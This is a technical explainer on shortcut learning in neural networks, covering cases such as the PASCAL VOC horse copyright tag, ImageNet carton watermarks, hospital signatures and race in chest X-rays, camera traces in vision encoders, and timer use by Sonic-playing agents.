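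Training matters at least as much as size. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard networks trained on small pictures still relied mostly on texture, while adding guidance from language during training shifted them towards shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports a similar shift from training modelled on how human sight develops.

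The shape-bias score has weaknesses that make it unwise to rank models only a few points apart. It ignores every answer that matches neither cue. Suppose one network gives 900 shape answers and 100 texture answers on the 1,280 pictures, and another gives 90 and 10. Both have a shape bias of 90%, although the second fails on almost every picture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also shows pictures in which the supposed texture includes recognizable outlines from its source image, so a "texture" answer may be based partly on shape. These problems are unlikely to explain the gap between 22% and 96%.

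### The tag on the horse photographs

Unlike backgrounds and textures, copyright tags are not part of the photographed scene. In the PASCAL VOC 2007 collection of 9,963 photographs, about a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag near the bottom, often in the left corner. The collection had served as a benchmark for years before anyone noticed the tags.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on this collection. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarises small local patterns in several regions of the picture and adds up the evidence. It used the tag and the network did not, although the case is often told as one about neural networks. The two had almost the same average precision, a score for how well a classifier ranks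 horse pictures above others, at 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

Heatmaps of the pixels behind each decision highlighted the tag, and editing the pictures confirmed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on it. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognized the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, it classified the picture as "horse". Removing the tag barely changed the deep network's decision.

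Only a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag, so the Fisher vector classifier must have used other cues too, including the hurdles at show-jumping events. For boats it relied on water at the bottom of the picture, and it mistook a shipwreck on land for an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that corner tags were easy for the classifier to learn because it keeps separate measurements for separate regions of the picture. The deep network had already learned about animals from the larger and more varied ImageNet, which included zebras and a type of horse.

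The deep network also used a shortcut. The network took only square pictures, so the researchers had filled the empty margins by repeating the pixels at the edge. In pictures of aeroplanes the filling was usually plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it as a cue. Changing the method of filling strongly affected the network's output. Nobody had spotted this by looking through heatmaps, and the researchers found it only when a program sorted the heatmaps into groups.

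### Watermarks in ImageNet

ImageNet has a similar flaw on a larger scale. Li and colleagues found that many training pictures in its "carton" class (cardboard boxes) have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. The text names a carton factory or someone to contact there. None of the carton pictures in ImageNet's test set has the watermark, and ResNet-50 got only 48% of them right, compared with 76% over all classes.

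To measure the effect, Li and colleagues made ImageNet-W, a copy of the test set with a transparent watermark on every picture. The watermark repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times. The watermarks in the training data have different wording, so a network that reacts to this one is responding to the presence of such writing rather than to a particular name.

| Model | Training pictures | Accuracy without watermark | Drop with watermark | Rise on "carton" pictures |
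|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | 26.7 points | 40 points |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 79.6% | 6.2 points | 34 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 400 million from the web | 72.7% | 4.9 points | 12 points |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 2 billion from the web | 77.9% | 3.6 points | 16 points |

The average drop across all the tested models was 10.7 points. The last column is better evidence of a shortcut, because text across a picture should make the object harder to recognize, yet it made cartons easier to recognize. CLIP shows the effect even though it wasn't trained on ImageNet. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in the web pictures used to train it, so in this case collecting more data reproduced the flaw.

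The overall drop in accuracy combines several effects. For ResNet-50, the watermark raised the average probability of "carton" by 7.6 points, much less than the 26.7-point drop in accuracy. For the two CLIP models in the table, that probability rose by only 0.03 points. Most of the remaining errors must have other causes, such as the watermark hiding part of the object or pushing the network towards other classes.

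Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, added random strings of characters to 998 ImageNet pictures and recorded the score that each of 20 networks gave to every class. Latin letters raised the scores of classes that naturally involve writing, such as "web site" and "book jacket". Chinese characters raised the scores of classes with no natural link to writing, including "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". In GoogLeNet, up to 285 of the 1,000 class scores were sensitive to Chinese characters. A higher score doesn't always change the network's final answer, so this number is an upper limit on the classes where the watermark decides the outcome.

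Many developers reuse a network trained on ImageNet and retrain only its last layer for a new task, and the sensitivity to watermarks can carry over. Bykov and colleagues removed the internal features that reacted most to Chinese characters. In one network retrained on a new set of 256 classes, removing the top 0.5% greatly reduced this sensitivity, and removing up to 10% did not noticeably harm accuracy.

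### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Repairs become harder when a picture contains several shortcuts. Li and colleagues tested this with UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures that each show a car against a background, with a second object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training pictures, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does the second object. The mismatches are independent, so both occur together in only 0.25% of the pictures (0.05 × 0.05).

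The table compares ordinary training with group DRO, which gives extra weight to the groups on which the network does worst. Group DRO needs labels for the shortcuts, and Li and colleagues labeled the background, the second object or both. The drops are in percentage points, relative to accuracy on pictures like the training data.

| Training | Accuracy on similar data | Drop: odd background | Drop: odd object | Drop: both odd |
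|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background labels | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Object labels | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Labels for both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Correcting for the background more than doubled the drop in accuracy caused by an odd object, and correcting for the object doubled the drop caused by an odd background. Li and colleagues compare this to Whac-A-Mole, a game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

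*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) gives a theory of the effect for a simplified linear model, in which the evidence from different cues adds up. As an invented example, suppose the car contributes 1 point towards the right answer. The background contributes 1.5 points when it matches and −1.5 when it doesn't, and the second object contributes 2 points when it matches and −2 when it doesn't. The network is right when the total is above zero.

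| Picture | With both shortcuts | With the background ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Both match | 1 + 1.5 + 2 = 4.5, right | 1 + 2 = 3, right |
| Odd background | 1 − 1.5 + 2 = 1.5, right | 1 + 2 = 3, right |
| Odd object | 1 + 1.5 − 2 = 0.5, right | 1 − 2 = −1, wrong |
| Both odd | 1 − 1.5 − 2 = −2.5, wrong | 1 − 2 = −1, wrong |

The matching background had been making up for the misleading object, so removing it exposes the network's reliance on the object, even though the network gives the object no more weight than before. Alavi proves that in this model, accuracy on the worst group never falls as a remedy covers more shortcuts, but accuracy on other groups can fall. The UrbanCars results show the same pattern, since with background labels the network did better on cars where both cues were unusual and worse on cars where only the object was unusual.

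On ImageNet, the side effects were often small. For instance, training on repainted pictures reduced the loss from missing texture by about 5 points but raised the watermark's effect on "carton" from 30 to 36 points. Several other side effects were a fraction of a point, which is weak evidence for a general law.

Some methods for finding shortcuts automatically assume that whatever a network learns first is the shortcut, so their results can depend on when they collect their evidence. On UrbanCars, the network followed the background in 82.6% of cases and the second object in 60.6% after one pass through the data. After two passes, it followed each about 71% of the time. A method that collected its evidence after the first pass mostly corrected for the background, while one that did so after the second pass corrected more for the object.

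Li and colleagues' remedy trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered picture, and a component that estimates which layers suit a new picture. It reduced the three drops on UrbanCars to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points while keeping accuracy on data similar to the training data at 96.7%. The method requires designers to know the types of shortcut in advance, and nobody knew about the horse tag or the carton watermark when those collections came out.

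### Vision-language models

Current systems often answer questions about pictures in words and are rarely trained on one fixed list of labels. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) searches automatically for shortcuts in such models. For each kind of object, GPT-4 lists up to 32 things that often appear alongside it, such as a street for a fire hydrant. A separate program finds the photographs where each of these things is most and least evident, and the model is tested on whether it reports the object in them. The search keeps the item that makes the largest difference to the model's answers.

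The table gives averages over the object types in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. A revision of the paper added Qwen3.5, a model released in February 2026.

| Model | Finds the object: cue present | Finds the object: cue absent | Reports a missing object: cue present | Reports a missing object: cue absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
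| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

These differences come from the strongest cue found for each object, so they describe a bad case rather than an average one. The photographs may also differ in other ways. For example, a hydrant in a warehouse could be smaller or half hidden, which would make it harder to see regardless of its surroundings. This problem doesn't affect the figures for missing objects, because those photographs contain no object to hide.

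In another test, Hosseini and colleagues deleted the parts of the picture that showed the object. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35.3% of COCO pictures with a strong cue and 15.1% of those without. Pictures with missing pieces are unlike anything in a model's training, which probably raises both numbers, but the difference between them again suggests that the model relies on the surroundings.

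Hosseini and colleagues told three models to focus on key details and avoid misleading backgrounds, but this did not help. In pictures with the cue but not the object, false reports rose from 9.5% to 16.4% for Qwen2-VL, from 11.0% to 15.1% for Llama-3.2 and from 12.5% to 24.6% for LLaVA. Part of the cause is the component that turns the picture into numbers for the language model. A simple classifier trained on those numbers alone showed a gap of about 6 points, similar to Qwen2-VL's on the same collection.

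Reliance on the watermark has fallen substantially, with the loss of accuracy dropping from 26.7 points in ResNet-50 to about 4 in CLIP. The trend for backgrounds is less clear. Qwen3.5 had smaller gaps than Qwen2-VL on COCO, but on a set of ImageNet classes its gap in finding objects was 13.8 points, compared with 6.7 for the older model. Hosseini and colleagues warn against using their results to rank models, so these figures don't prove that the newer model is worse, but they give little support to the idea that the problem goes away with newer releases. In results from November 2026, Bersch and colleagues also found a loss in every model they tried.

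The evidence is weakest for the most capable systems. The open models in SpurLens have 7 to 11 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024. Waterbirds doesn't provide the missing evidence, because Hosseini and colleagues found it too easy for vision-language models not trained on it.

### When the background is good evidence

Cows stand on grass more often than camels do, so grass is useful evidence when identifying a distant animal, as Xiao and colleagues accept. People also use context, and may need it when an object is blurred. Bersch and colleagues found that networks were 12 to 16 points less accurate when objects appeared on plain backgrounds than in the original photographs, so natural surroundings help networks as well as mislead them.

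Using the background is justified when it helps predict the animal in the pictures being classified. In the earlier collection, 95% of cows and 5% of camels were on grass, so grass favours "cow" by 19 to 1. Suppose an animal on grass has a blurred outline that fits a camel twice as well as a cow. If the two clues are independent and the animals equally common, the combined odds are 19 to 2 in favour of a cow, or about 90%. "Cow" is therefore the better answer for pictures that follow the same pattern. On a farm where both animals graze in the same field, the grass carries no information, and the odds are 2 to 1 for a camel.

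The correct answer for the same blurred picture thus depends on where the classifier will be used. Biologists using wildlife cameras like Beery's face this choice. If they leave the cameras in place, they can accept a network that has learned which animals visit which site, but if they move the cameras, they need one that recognizes the animal anywhere. If they want to find out whether a species has spread into new habitat, a network that relies on habitat will tend to miss the animals that have moved there.

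When a picture is clear enough that the outline alone identifies the object, the background adds little and shouldn't overturn the answer. The objection therefore applies less to the cat with an elephant's skin or the pasted objects of Xiao and colleagues, many of which a person would recognize at once. It doesn't apply to the horse tag at all, unless the classifier were only meant to sort more pictures from the same photographer.

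Bell and Wang call researchers' reasons for labelling a correlation spurious "pragmatic frames", meaning that they depend on what the correlation does in practice and not on a fixed statistical test. In one of their examples, a statistically spurious correlation is still useful. The moon affects both the tides and how bright the night is, so a model that predicted tides from brightness might do fairly well, even though brightness doesn't move the sea.

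The three tests can also give different results for the same network. Texture is relevant to recognizing an elephant and works well on new photographs from ImageNet, so it passes two of the tests, but it fails the third because a person wouldn't use it. Bell and Wang question how firm that third standard is, because most studies of human vision recruit people from wealthy Western societies, and some findings change when researchers repeat the studies elsewhere.

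Whether a cue is relevant depends on the available labels. Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet picture of someone holding up a fish they caught. Its label is "tench", a species of fish, and ImageNet has no class for "angler" or "person". Under that label, the person is background and using them to classify the image is a shortcut, but they would be relevant if the label were "fishing trip".

Developers could settle much of the dispute by stating where they expect a classifier to work before they test it. "Natural" changes in the data might mean photographs from another city or another continent, and a correlation can hold across cities but not across continents. Bell and Wang cite a proposal that people with different interests, including both users and developers, should define these tests.

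## Information in the input that nobody listed

Anyone who looks closely can notice a photograph's background or a visible watermark. Other information is invisible to people or is somewhere nobody thinks to look, so designers don't list it as something the network can observe. Sometimes designers leave out a variable on purpose to stop the network from using it. In both cases, the network may still receive the information.

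### Which hospital took the X-ray

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They kept images from a group of Indiana hospitals for testing. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department.

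The table gives each network's AUC, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen image with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
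| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 when their test images were mixed, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on each hospital separately. The mixed score can be higher because the hospital itself predicts the label. About 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without came from the NIH. Suppose a rule uses only the hospital and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. Given a random pair, one with pneumonia and one without, the rule is right about 73% of the time and wrong about 2% of the time. In the remaining pairs, both images come from the same hospital, so they tie and count as half. This gives an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a rule of this kind.

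Another network, trained to identify which hospital an image came from, was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in a corner to mark left or right. But the network did not need the token. In a sample of 100 NIH images, about 36 of 49 image regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

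These results show that the hospital could be identified from the images, but not that the pneumonia networks used that information. To test whether they did, Zech and colleagues built five datasets, each with 10,000 patients per hospital. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia the same in every dataset but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
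|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital was a better predictor of the diagnosis, the networks scored higher on new images from the same hospitals but not on images from Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because those images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the widening gap between the last two columns is stronger evidence than the fall in the Indiana scores alone.

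Training and using a network at a single hospital doesn't necessarily solve the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department in all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers later discovered that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours.

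### COVID-19 and the source of the data

Early in the pandemic, many researchers took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another. Any consistent difference between the collections then predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this practice in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). They took positive images from a collection of 408 images gathered from scientific papers and websites, and negative images from 112,120 NIH X-rays.

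The networks did well on held-out images from the same collections but lost half their performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first dataset, although DeGrave and colleagues had expected training data from a single region to be safer. The Spanish negatives all came from one hospital, while the positives came from several hospitals and from a later period.

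Simpler networks had the same gap. The gap also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so a mismatch in labels is a less likely explanation.

Heatmaps suggested that the networks were using the left and right markers, so DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The negative image's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. The positive image's log odds fell by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None affected the positive image as much as the marker did, and only four affected the negative image as much. In another test, moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture raised the odds about 700-fold. These effects come from a few edited images and aren't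 averages over all patients.

Testing at a new hospital can miss shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, at hospitals outside the training data. If men tested positive more often than women everywhere, a network that used sex would do better than chance at every hospital without finding any sign of disease in the lungs.

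*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) presents a way to check a dataset for shortcuts before training a diagnostic network on it. The method uses networks that each detect one image property, such as sharpness, and tests whether that property separates positive from negative cases. Sharpness and contrast did so in COVIDx, a widely available collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections assembled by medical professionals. Finding no shortcut among the tested properties would not rule out one based on others, such as markers or posture.

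Newer and larger models also pick up hospital signatures. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are Unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen examined ten models trained on large collections of tissue images. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, and every model strongly encoded which medical centre an image came from. Biology had more influence than medical centre on which images a model treated as similar in only one of the ten models, and only slightly. When the models got a cancer type wrong, they tended to confuse the image with images of other cancers from the same centre.

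### Reading race from scans

Designers often leave out race deliberately, whereas they had overlooked hospital identity. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans alone, which radiologists generally believe is impossible. The networks achieved an AUC between 0.91 and 0.99 on chest X-rays, including at hospitals outside the training data, and 0.81 on mammograms.

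The researchers looked for an obvious proxy and did not find one. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the recorded diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together gave 0.65. However, a network trained on data in which diseases were equally distributed between the groups had an AUC of only 0.75, so disease patterns may contribute more than the other tests suggest.

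They then degraded the images to find out where the information was. The table combines their results with those from *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same study. The figures come from different comparisons between racial groups, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Change to the chest X-ray | Was the network trained on changed images? | AUC for race |
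|---|---|---|
| Resolution reduced, but to no less than 160 × 160 pixels | Yes | Above 0.95 |
| Brightest pixels dimmed, to hide bone | Yes | About 0.95 |
| One of nine squares blanked out | Yes | 0.90 to 0.91 |
| Only one of nine squares shown | Yes | 0.60 to 0.88 |
| Noise added | No | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurred | No | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| Areas highlighted by heatmaps covered | No | At least 0.67 |

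Networks could still predict race to some extent from images of only 4 × 4 pixels. The researchers also filtered out broad shapes, leaving only fine detail. Networks trained on these images still predicted race well even when the radiologists on the team could no longer recognize them as X-rays.

The networks in the last three rows were trained on unaltered images. Their lower scores may be partly due to the unfamiliar input, so the scores don't show that noise or blurring removes the information. Together, the experiments suggest that information about race is spread across the image, so a designer can't remove it by cropping out one region.

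The finding doesn't extend to every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race less accurately and did not generalize well to other institutions. Its experiments suggest the networks inferred race from other characteristics that differed between racial groups.

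### Why leaving a variable out does not withhold it

Deleting the race column from patient records removes only one source of information about race. Suppose some function g recovers a variable V, such as race, from the image x, so that g(x) ≈ V. Any rule r(x, V) then has a close equivalent, r(x, g(x)), that needs only the image. A network can learn this second rule even if its designer never supplies V.

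Training rewards such a rule if V helps to predict the label. Suppose 30% of one group and 10% of another have a disease in the training data, and a scan shows signs that are twice as common in people with the disease. The probability of disease is then 46% for a patient from the first group and 18% for a patient from the second. A network that can tell the groups apart will reduce its training error by making different predictions for the two patients, even when their scans show the same signs.

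Banerjee and colleagues trained a network to detect disease, froze it, and replaced its final layer with a new one trained to predict race. The AUC was 0.80 for Asian patients, 0.86 for Black patients and 0.84 for White patients. They concluded that networks trained for diagnosis were likely to use cues related to race in their decisions. The 2022 version of their paper leaves this experiment out of its main text.

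Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) explain in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that a new layer's ability to read race from a network's internal features doesn't show that the diagnosis depends on race. The new layer learns its own way of combining those features, which may differ from the way the diagnosis layer combines them. Suppose the network reduces each scan to two numbers, a and b, and the diagnosis depends on a + b, while a − b indicates race. Scans with the values (3, 1) and (1, 3) both get a diagnosis score of 4, but their race scores are 2 and −2. A new layer could read race perfectly from a − b, which the diagnosis doesn't use.

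Glocker and colleagues also examined differences in the networks' diagnoses. They set each network's threshold so that it wrongly cleared 20% of the scans that had a finding. For Black patients, the rate was 23% in one dataset and 25% in the other. These rates stayed the same when they tested each dataset with the network trained on the other, which suggests that the make-up of the test data was at least partly responsible for the higher rates. After they resampled the test data to balance race, age and disease rates, the rates for Black patients fell to 20% and 21%.

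For pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, however, differences remained after resampling. The networks detected it in 72% of Black and 78% of White patients in one dataset, and in 80% and 85% in the other. Gichoya and colleagues tested only whether AI models can detect race. They state that AI models "appear to make use of this capability", but they cite earlier studies for the differences in diagnosis, and neither their experiments nor those studies establish that detecting race causes the differences.

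### Traces of the camera

Ordinary photographs carry similar hidden information. A vision encoder is a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use, and similar pictures should get similar numbers. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested 47 of them. The numbers many of them produced contained readable traces of the camera and of later processing, such as JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding detail. With 95% of each picture masked, all the encoders trained to match images with captions could identify the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and some more than 30%, compared with 11% for guessing.

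To test whether these traces affect decisions, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Each encoder had to match a photograph to its partner from the other camera. In one version of the test, all the wrong options came from the partner's type of camera. In the other, they came from the same type as the original photograph, so matching by camera would lead to a wrong answer. All the encoders did worse in the second version, and at least one fell from near-perfect accuracy to below 85%.

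In *Invisible Shortcuts* (August 2026), Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues investigated why encoders learn these traces. They suspected it was because some subjects are usually photographed or processed in particular ways. In a collection of about 40 million web images with camera records, for example, photographs captioned as football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs captioned as plots of land.

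To test whether a network would rely on compression as a cue, researchers recompressed the ImageNet training pictures. They assigned each class, such as one kind of dog, one of 22 JPEG settings, which could be a particular quality level. They used that setting for a chosen share of the class's pictures and random settings for the rest. As the share rose, a ResNet-50 trained on the pictures became less accurate on ordinary test images but more accurate on test images compressed by the same rule. When every training picture used its class's setting, the network's internal features grouped images more by compression than by what they showed.

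Stojnić and colleagues also tested how much the JPEG setting affects decisions. They labelled each test picture according to the most similar pictures in a reference set. First they gave reference pictures of the right class the same JPEG setting as the test picture and those of other classes a different one, then they reversed this. The difference in accuracy between the two arrangements shows how much the setting matters. They repeated the test with changes in image size, and used the paired photographs to measure the effect of the camera.

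The table gives these differences, in percentage points, for a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures. It also covers two remedies. One randomly blurs the training pictures and changes their colours. The other adds a layer after training that makes the JPEG setting harder to read.

| Remedy | Accuracy | JPEG effect | Resizing effect | Camera effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
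| Random blurring and colour changes | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Added layer | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Both | 76.5% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

These effects are small, even though the test arranges the reference pictures to maximize them, and they are larger in encoders trained on captions. The added layer targets only JPEG compression, but it also reduced the effects of resizing and the camera. This differs from the Whac-A-Mole pattern that Li and colleagues found with visible shortcuts, probably because the hidden traces have more in common with one another than a background has with a nearby object.

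Training on generated images instead of photographs doesn't avoid the problem. Stojnić and colleagues trained a network on generated images, all saved with the same JPEG settings, and it was about as sensitive to compression and resizing as one trained on photographs. The image generator had apparently learned to reproduce traces of compression and resizing along with the subjects of the pictures.

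### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Camera traces have names, so a designer who knew about them could list them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that images also contain useful patterns that people have no description for. They were trying to explain adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network give the wrong answer.

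Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let f(x) be a number computed from the image x. The feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, so that it tends to point to the right label. It is robust if the average stays positive after the most damaging small change to each image. A useful feature that fails this test is called non-robust. For example, a feature with an average of 0.1 is useful, but if a small change to each image can always lower y·f(x) by 0.2, the average falls to −0.1 and the feature is non-robust.

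To test whether networks learn real patterns of this kind, Ilyas and colleagues took small photographs from ten classes and altered each one very slightly, until a trained network assigned it to a different class. They then labelled each picture with its new class, so one that still looked exactly like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network only on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

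When the researchers chose the new classes at random, the second network got 63.3% of the ordinary photographs right, compared with 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, they labeled every picture with the class that came after its own in the list. A network that learned from the visible objects would then get every ordinary photograph wrong. The network they trained got 43.7% right, so it must have learned from the slight alterations, and what it learned also worked on unaltered photographs.

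Non-robust features work on ordinary held-out photographs but fail when someone deliberately alters the image, so they are not always shortcuts in the sense of rules that fail on new data. They show that a description of the visible objects can leave out much of what a network can use.

### Circuits that used their surroundings

The most literal examples of unlisted inputs come from evolved electronic circuits rather than trained neural networks. In these experiments, a computer generates many random circuit designs, tests them on real hardware, and makes altered copies of the best ones. Repeating this over many generations selects for circuits that work, regardless of how they do it.

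In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit that told a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. It ran within an area of 100 logic cells on a reconfigurable chip, without a clock. The circuit worked almost perfectly. Some of its cells had no wired path to the output, but fixing them at a constant value made the circuit perform worse, so they must have influenced the others through some physical effect that the wiring diagram did not show. The circuit also worked less well on another part of the same chip, or at temperatures outside the range in which it had evolved.

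In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*, Bird and Layzell (2002) tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal by itself. One successful circuit turned out to be a radio receiver. It used the tracks on its circuit board as an aerial, picked up signals from nearby computers, and amplified them to produce the required output.

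These circuits could exploit heat, stray signals and the quirks of a particular chip because selection acted on the physical device. A neural network on an ordinary computer has much less opportunity to do this, because it works on the numbers passed to it and the hardware is built to keep other influences out. Any unlisted information it uses normally has to be in those numbers, as the hospital and camera traces were. The oscillator was not supposed to have any input, so its designers would have had no inputs to list.

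## Level layout and object position in video games

Video games are convenient for studying shortcuts because an agent receives only what the game puts on the screen, and a researcher can change one object there while leaving the rest alone. Game agents also act over hundreds of steps, so an agent that follows an unintended cue can navigate skilfully to the wrong place.

### Random levels from one generator

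Researchers used to train and test game-playing agents on the same levels, where an agent could score well by memorising moves. They turned to procedural generation to prevent this, using a program to build each level from random numbers. The supply of levels is almost unlimited, so researchers can test an agent on ones it has never seen.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the game CoinRun to measure how well agents generalize to new levels. A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right, which gives the only reward. The level ends when the character takes the coin, hits an obstacle or reaches 1,000 steps. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new levels than on their training levels, and a gap was still noticeable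 with 16,000.

The same group at OpenAI then made Procgen, a set of 16 such games. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) explain that the generator varies the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear. They expected this variety to force agents to learn robust policies. In one experiment they removed it by training agents on levels in a fixed order. The agents became competent at the first several levels of most games, but tests with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing of general use.

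Random levels therefore prevent one kind of failure, but the training and test levels come from the same generator, so anything the generator never varies is the same in both. In CoinRun, the coin is at the far right of every level, so a hundred thousand levels provide no more evidence than one about whether the agent should go to the coin or to the end of the level.

### The timer in Sonic

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found agents using a part of the screen that plays no role in the game. They trained agents on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, rewarding them for moving forward through the level, and tested them on 11 others. Heatmaps of what influenced the agents highlighted the score and timer display in the corner. The game is deterministic, so the same moves from the same start always have the same result. In a familiar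 level, an agent can use the timer to choose the next move in a sequence that worked before.

Song and colleagues trained another agent that saw only this display. It still reached a reward of 5,000, the same reward to which they had trained the ordinary agents. The display is therefore enough to master the training levels, though an agent that sees the whole screen may not rely on it.

Better evidence came from covering the display with a black rectangle during training. Average reward on the test levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. These gains are two to three times the standard deviation between training runs, which was 40. The rectangle did not cover the other cues highlighted in the heatmaps, clouds and background textures, which slide backwards as the character advances.

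Song and colleagues use the term "observational overfitting" for learning from features of the observation that are irrelevant to how the game works. They write the observation in level θ as h(f(s), g_θ(s)), where s is the underlying state of the game, such as the positions of the objects. The function f produces the part of the picture that works the same way in every level, g_θ produces the part that varies by level, and h combines the two.

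A simplified version of the linear example shows why training can't separate the two parts. Suppose the state is a single number s and the right action is also s. In the only training level, f(s) = s and g(s) = s, so the agent sees the same number twice. The rule "action = αf + (1 − α)g" is then right for every value of α, which gives infinitely many perfect solutions. If g(s) = −s in a new level, the rule's output becomes (2α − 1)s. This is still right if α is 1, always zero if α is 0.5, and the opposite of the right action if α is 0.

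Song and colleagues also derived the solution that training finds in a one-step control problem where the varying parts of different levels have nothing in common. If the policy's weights start at zero and it trains on m levels, it ends up giving the stable part a weight of m/(m + 1) and the varying part of each training level a weight of 1/(m + 1). The weights are equal with one level, and the stable part's weight rises to 0.9 with nine. Random starting weights add further error, because training never corrects weights that make no difference in the training levels.

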